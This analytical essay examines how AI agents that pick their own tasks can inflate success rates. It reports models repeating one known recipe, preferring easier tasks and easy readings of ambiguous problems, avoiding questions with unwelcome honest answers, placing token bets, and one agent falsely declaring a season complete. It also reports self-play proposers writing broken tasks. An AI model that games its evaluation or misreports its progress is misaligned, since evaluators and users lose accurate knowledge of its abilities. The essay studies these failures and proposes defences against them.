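GPT-5 had a median success rate of 100% when choosing its own tasks, but its median score on the test was 17%. A player who knows one recipe out of six and guesses wrong on the others would get the same score, so the typical run had apparently found one recipe and repeated it.

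The share of easy choices is a poor measure by itself, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show. Its share, 62%, is almost the same as the human figure, but in every run the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Depending on the order of the list, it therefore chose two-ingredient potions almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. It also kept choosing a potion it usually failed to brew, so its main problem was repetition rather than a preference for easy goals.

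Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its success rate on the tasks it chose to 99%, but its test score to only 32%. Telling it to act like a human participant made almost no difference.

The game doesn't show whether GPT-5 has a fixed habit or was following the only feedback it had, because the researchers never varied what counted as success. An evaluator could find out by telling the model about the final test at the start of half the runs. If GPT-5 was following the feedback, it would start learning the other recipes in those runs rather than carrying on as before out of habit.

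*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) looked for the same kind of preference in 20 models. Each model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and then had to do the one it picked. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices.

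At the same output length, most models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models. It had a correlation of 0.83 with a general index of capability among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that don't, though the second figure could be chance with so few models.

The prompt offered no score, so the models can't have been following an announced one. They may have chosen short lists because training rewarded them for getting whole answers right, rather than because long lists are tedious. All three tedious tasks have right answers, unlike the creative ones, and a list of 160 temperatures gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake as a list of 80. Changing the score would test this explanation too. If the evaluator gave a point for each correct conversion, the longer list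 would be worth about twice as much, and a model that still chose the shorter one would probably be doing so out of habit.

Wang and colleagues also found that several models strongly favoured options in one position on the page. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the first of two professional tasks by odds of about 257 to 1, so the evaluator has to randomise the order. They found too that all 20 models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, a kind of selection that an evaluator would miss by checking only for difficulty.

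### Easy choices inside a task

An agent can attempt every task and still answer easier versions of some of them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports that when a question is ambiguous, Google DeepMind's Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is "easiest to answer", even if it would be obvious to an expert that this reading was not intended. In First Proof's opening round, one of two versions of Aletheia misread problem 5, but the other solved it from the same text, so it was possible to work out the intended reading.

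Aletheia misread 50 Erdős problems, most of them because Feng and colleagues had not told it which of several accepted meanings Bloom's site uses for terms such as "convolution".

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 misread the problem. That share would also exaggerate any preference for easy readings, because the agent is more likely to answer correctly when it reads a problem the easy way. Suppose an agent picks readings at random for 200 ambiguous problems, taking the easy reading for half and the intended one for the rest. If it solves 50% of the easy versions and 5% of the intended ones, it gets 50 correct answers to the wrong question and 5 to the right one, without preferring either reading. To measure the preference, graders have to record how the agent read every problem, including those it got wrong. The evaluator can then supply the missing definitions and rerun the misread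 problems, and if the agent still chooses the trivial reading, it has a preference for it.

A token bet is the betting equivalent of an easy reading. KellyBench (Grady and colleagues) requires agents to bet on every matchday so that they work on their forecasts instead of abstaining, but it deliberately allows penny bets so that agents can protect their bankroll.

One GPT-5.4 run made about 160 tool calls to build and test forecasting models before its first bet. It found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the bookmakers' odds, with a log loss of 0.974 against 0.971. It then bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays. This was good judgement, because it couldn't expect to overcome the bookmaker's margin with those forecasts. One Kimi K2.5 run also placed token bets, of a tenth of a penny, but only after wrongly declaring the season complete six times. Nothing in the published account suggests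 that it had checked for an edge and found none.

The stakes alone can't show whether an agent is betting pennies out of caution or to avoid the work. Besides asking for a probability on every match, the evaluator can offer better odds on some of them. A careful agent will bet more once the odds are clearly favourable by its own forecasts, while an agent that is avoiding the work will keep betting pennies.

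### Surgeons and job-training agencies

People with published success rates face the same incentive if they can influence which cases they take. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can often see risks that are missing from the records, and can improve their published rates by turning away patients who have them.

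Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested for this in *Is More Information Better?*, using data from 1987 to 1994 on older patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, and judged patients' health by hospital use in the year before admission, which surgeons could not alter afterwards. On this measure, bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4% to 5% healthier relative to those in other states. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. These patients' care became more expensive, and outcomes worsened, particularly for the sicker ones.

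Defenders of the report cards reply that surgery improved. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) found that the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths within 30 days fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. It also found no sign that surgeons were driving patients out of state for surgery.

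Both sides may be partly right. The death rates count only patients who had surgery, so they measure success on attempts. They can fall because surgeons improve, because surgeons choose healthier patients, or both. Dranove and colleagues' heart-attack patients are closer to a fixed pool, because surgeons don't choose who has a heart attack. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about patients as a whole, but it covers only the first few years and can't rule out that surgery itself improved.

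Job-training agencies had even more freedom to choose. Under the US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the government rewarded local agencies partly for the share of trainees who had jobs when they left. Far more people were eligible than the agencies could enrol. *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates under the Job Training Partnership Act* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1993) compared trainees in Tennessee with the wider eligible population and estimated that the placement rate would have been about 62% instead of 71% if agencies had enrolled eligible people at random.

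However, people with an incentive to choose easy cases don't always do so. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) found that staff at one training centre in Texas tended to accept the less employable applicants, apparently because they wanted to help those most in need. An evaluator should therefore measure how an agent chooses instead of inferring it from the incentive.

### Models that write their own training tasks

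Some developers now train models on tasks that the models write themselves. In the usual arrangement, called self-play, one role proposes tasks and another solves them, and a single model often plays both. Rewarding the proposer whenever the solver succeeds would encourage it to write easy tasks, so developers use other rewards. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a common version in which the proposer earns its reward when the solver fails. In R-Zero, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the proposer learns to write problems at the limit of what the solver can do.

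Rewarding difficulty can produce broken tasks instead of easy ones. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the output of short Python programs they had written themselves. The reward for proposing a program was one minus the success rate at predicting its output. In some runs, a filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy in those runs rose from about 14% before training to between 67% and 71%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards tested.

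Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, on how the computer displayed decimals, or on side effects. In half the unfiltered runs, the solver's reward also depended on how many of its 16 answers agreed, whether or not they were right. Within about 200 training steps, the solver's answers in those runs nearly all agreed, and they were almost always wrong.

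When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the programs that had failed the check through the filter, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind, the usual measure, collapsed only when around 40% got through. An evaluator who lets agents propose tasks should therefore inspect the tasks themselves rather than wait for the test score to fall.

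When no program can check the answers, an agent may well drift towards easy tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a model writing open-ended tasks tends to favour clean, familiar ones and neglect rare, demanding ones. Without a success rate to guide it, the model may also swing between trivial tasks and impossible ones.

*CompassPlay* (2026) compares each proposed task with a fixed set of reference problems that have known solutions. It rewards the task if training on it would change the solver in much the same direction as training on the reference problems. This beat rewarding difficulty on all eight benchmarks, by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 points on mathematics problems unlike the training tasks. The gains are modest, but they suggest that rewarding tasks for usefulness works better than rewarding them for difficulty.

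None of these designs rewards the proposer when the solver succeeds, so they don't show how far a model would drift toward easy tasks if it earned more by succeeding on tasks it chose. Evaluators create that incentive when they rank agents by success rate on attempted tasks.

### Defences and how they fail

Scoring the agent on the whole pool of tasks is the simplest defence, but without a penalty for failure it encourages agents to attempt even hopeless tasks. It also doesn't stop agents from interpreting tasks in ways that make them easier, and evaluators can't use it when the agent writes its own tasks, because there is no fixed pool.

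Requiring a minimum coverage limits how many tasks an agent can skip, but the agent can still skip the hardest ones. With a minimum of 80%, for example, Agent A could still skip all 20 hard tasks. In a betting evaluation, an agent can meet the requirement with tiny bets, so the evaluator would also need to set a minimum stake. That would force an agent with no edge to lose money.

Hiding difficulty labels helps only if the agent can't judge difficulty for itself. Language models can often do this, at least roughly, from the text of the task. In the potion game, the number of ingredients revealed the difficulty, and players needed that number to choose a recipe. An agent with good judgement also needs to know how hard a task is to decide whether to refuse it, so hiding that information can make its refusals less accurate.

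Weighting tasks by difficulty gives agents a reason to attempt hard ones. One method is to score each success as 1 point divided by other agents' average success rate on that kind of task. If those rates are 90% for easy tasks, 50% for medium and 10% for hard, a success earns 1.1, 2 or 10 points respectively. An agent of average ability then averages 1 point per attempt, whichever tasks it chooses.

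Large weights make the score noisy. If this agent attempts the 20 hard tasks, its expected score is 20 points, but it has a 12% chance of scoring nothing and a 13% chance of scoring 40 or more. Broken tasks can also get large weights, because a task that nobody can solve looks extremely hard. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that happens to give the same wrong answer may earn a huge number of points. The evaluator should cap the weights and check any task that no agent has solved.

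Neither the agent being scored nor its developer should supply the difficulty ratings. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Better record-keeping may explain part of this, but every extra risk factor recorded also made a hospital's adjusted death rate look better. An agent or developer that rates the agent's tasks could similarly improve the agent's score by overstating their difficulty.

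Weighting tasks by value avoids rewarding difficulty for its own sake, but value is harder to measure. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that trainees' employment soon after leaving a programme was a poor guide to how much the training helped them in the long run. The trainees who were easiest to place might have found work anyway. Similarly, the value of an agent's success is what the user gains compared with having a person or a cheaper program do the task.

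Random audits deter an agent from picking easy tasks only if the audit results count towards its score. The evaluator can announce that it will rank agents by their estimated number of successes on the whole pool, using the audit results to estimate how each agent would have done on the tasks it declined. An agent then gains nothing on average by declining a task it could have solved, provided it can't predict which tasks will be audited. It also has a reason to try hard on the declined tasks that the audit makes it attempt.

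The audit costs money, though, and a small one leaves a wide margin of error. Once its results are used to score the tasks the agent declined, the ranking also stops rewarding good decisions about which tasks to decline. An evaluator who values restraint should therefore report the penalised score on the agent's free choices separately, and use the audit to interpret it.
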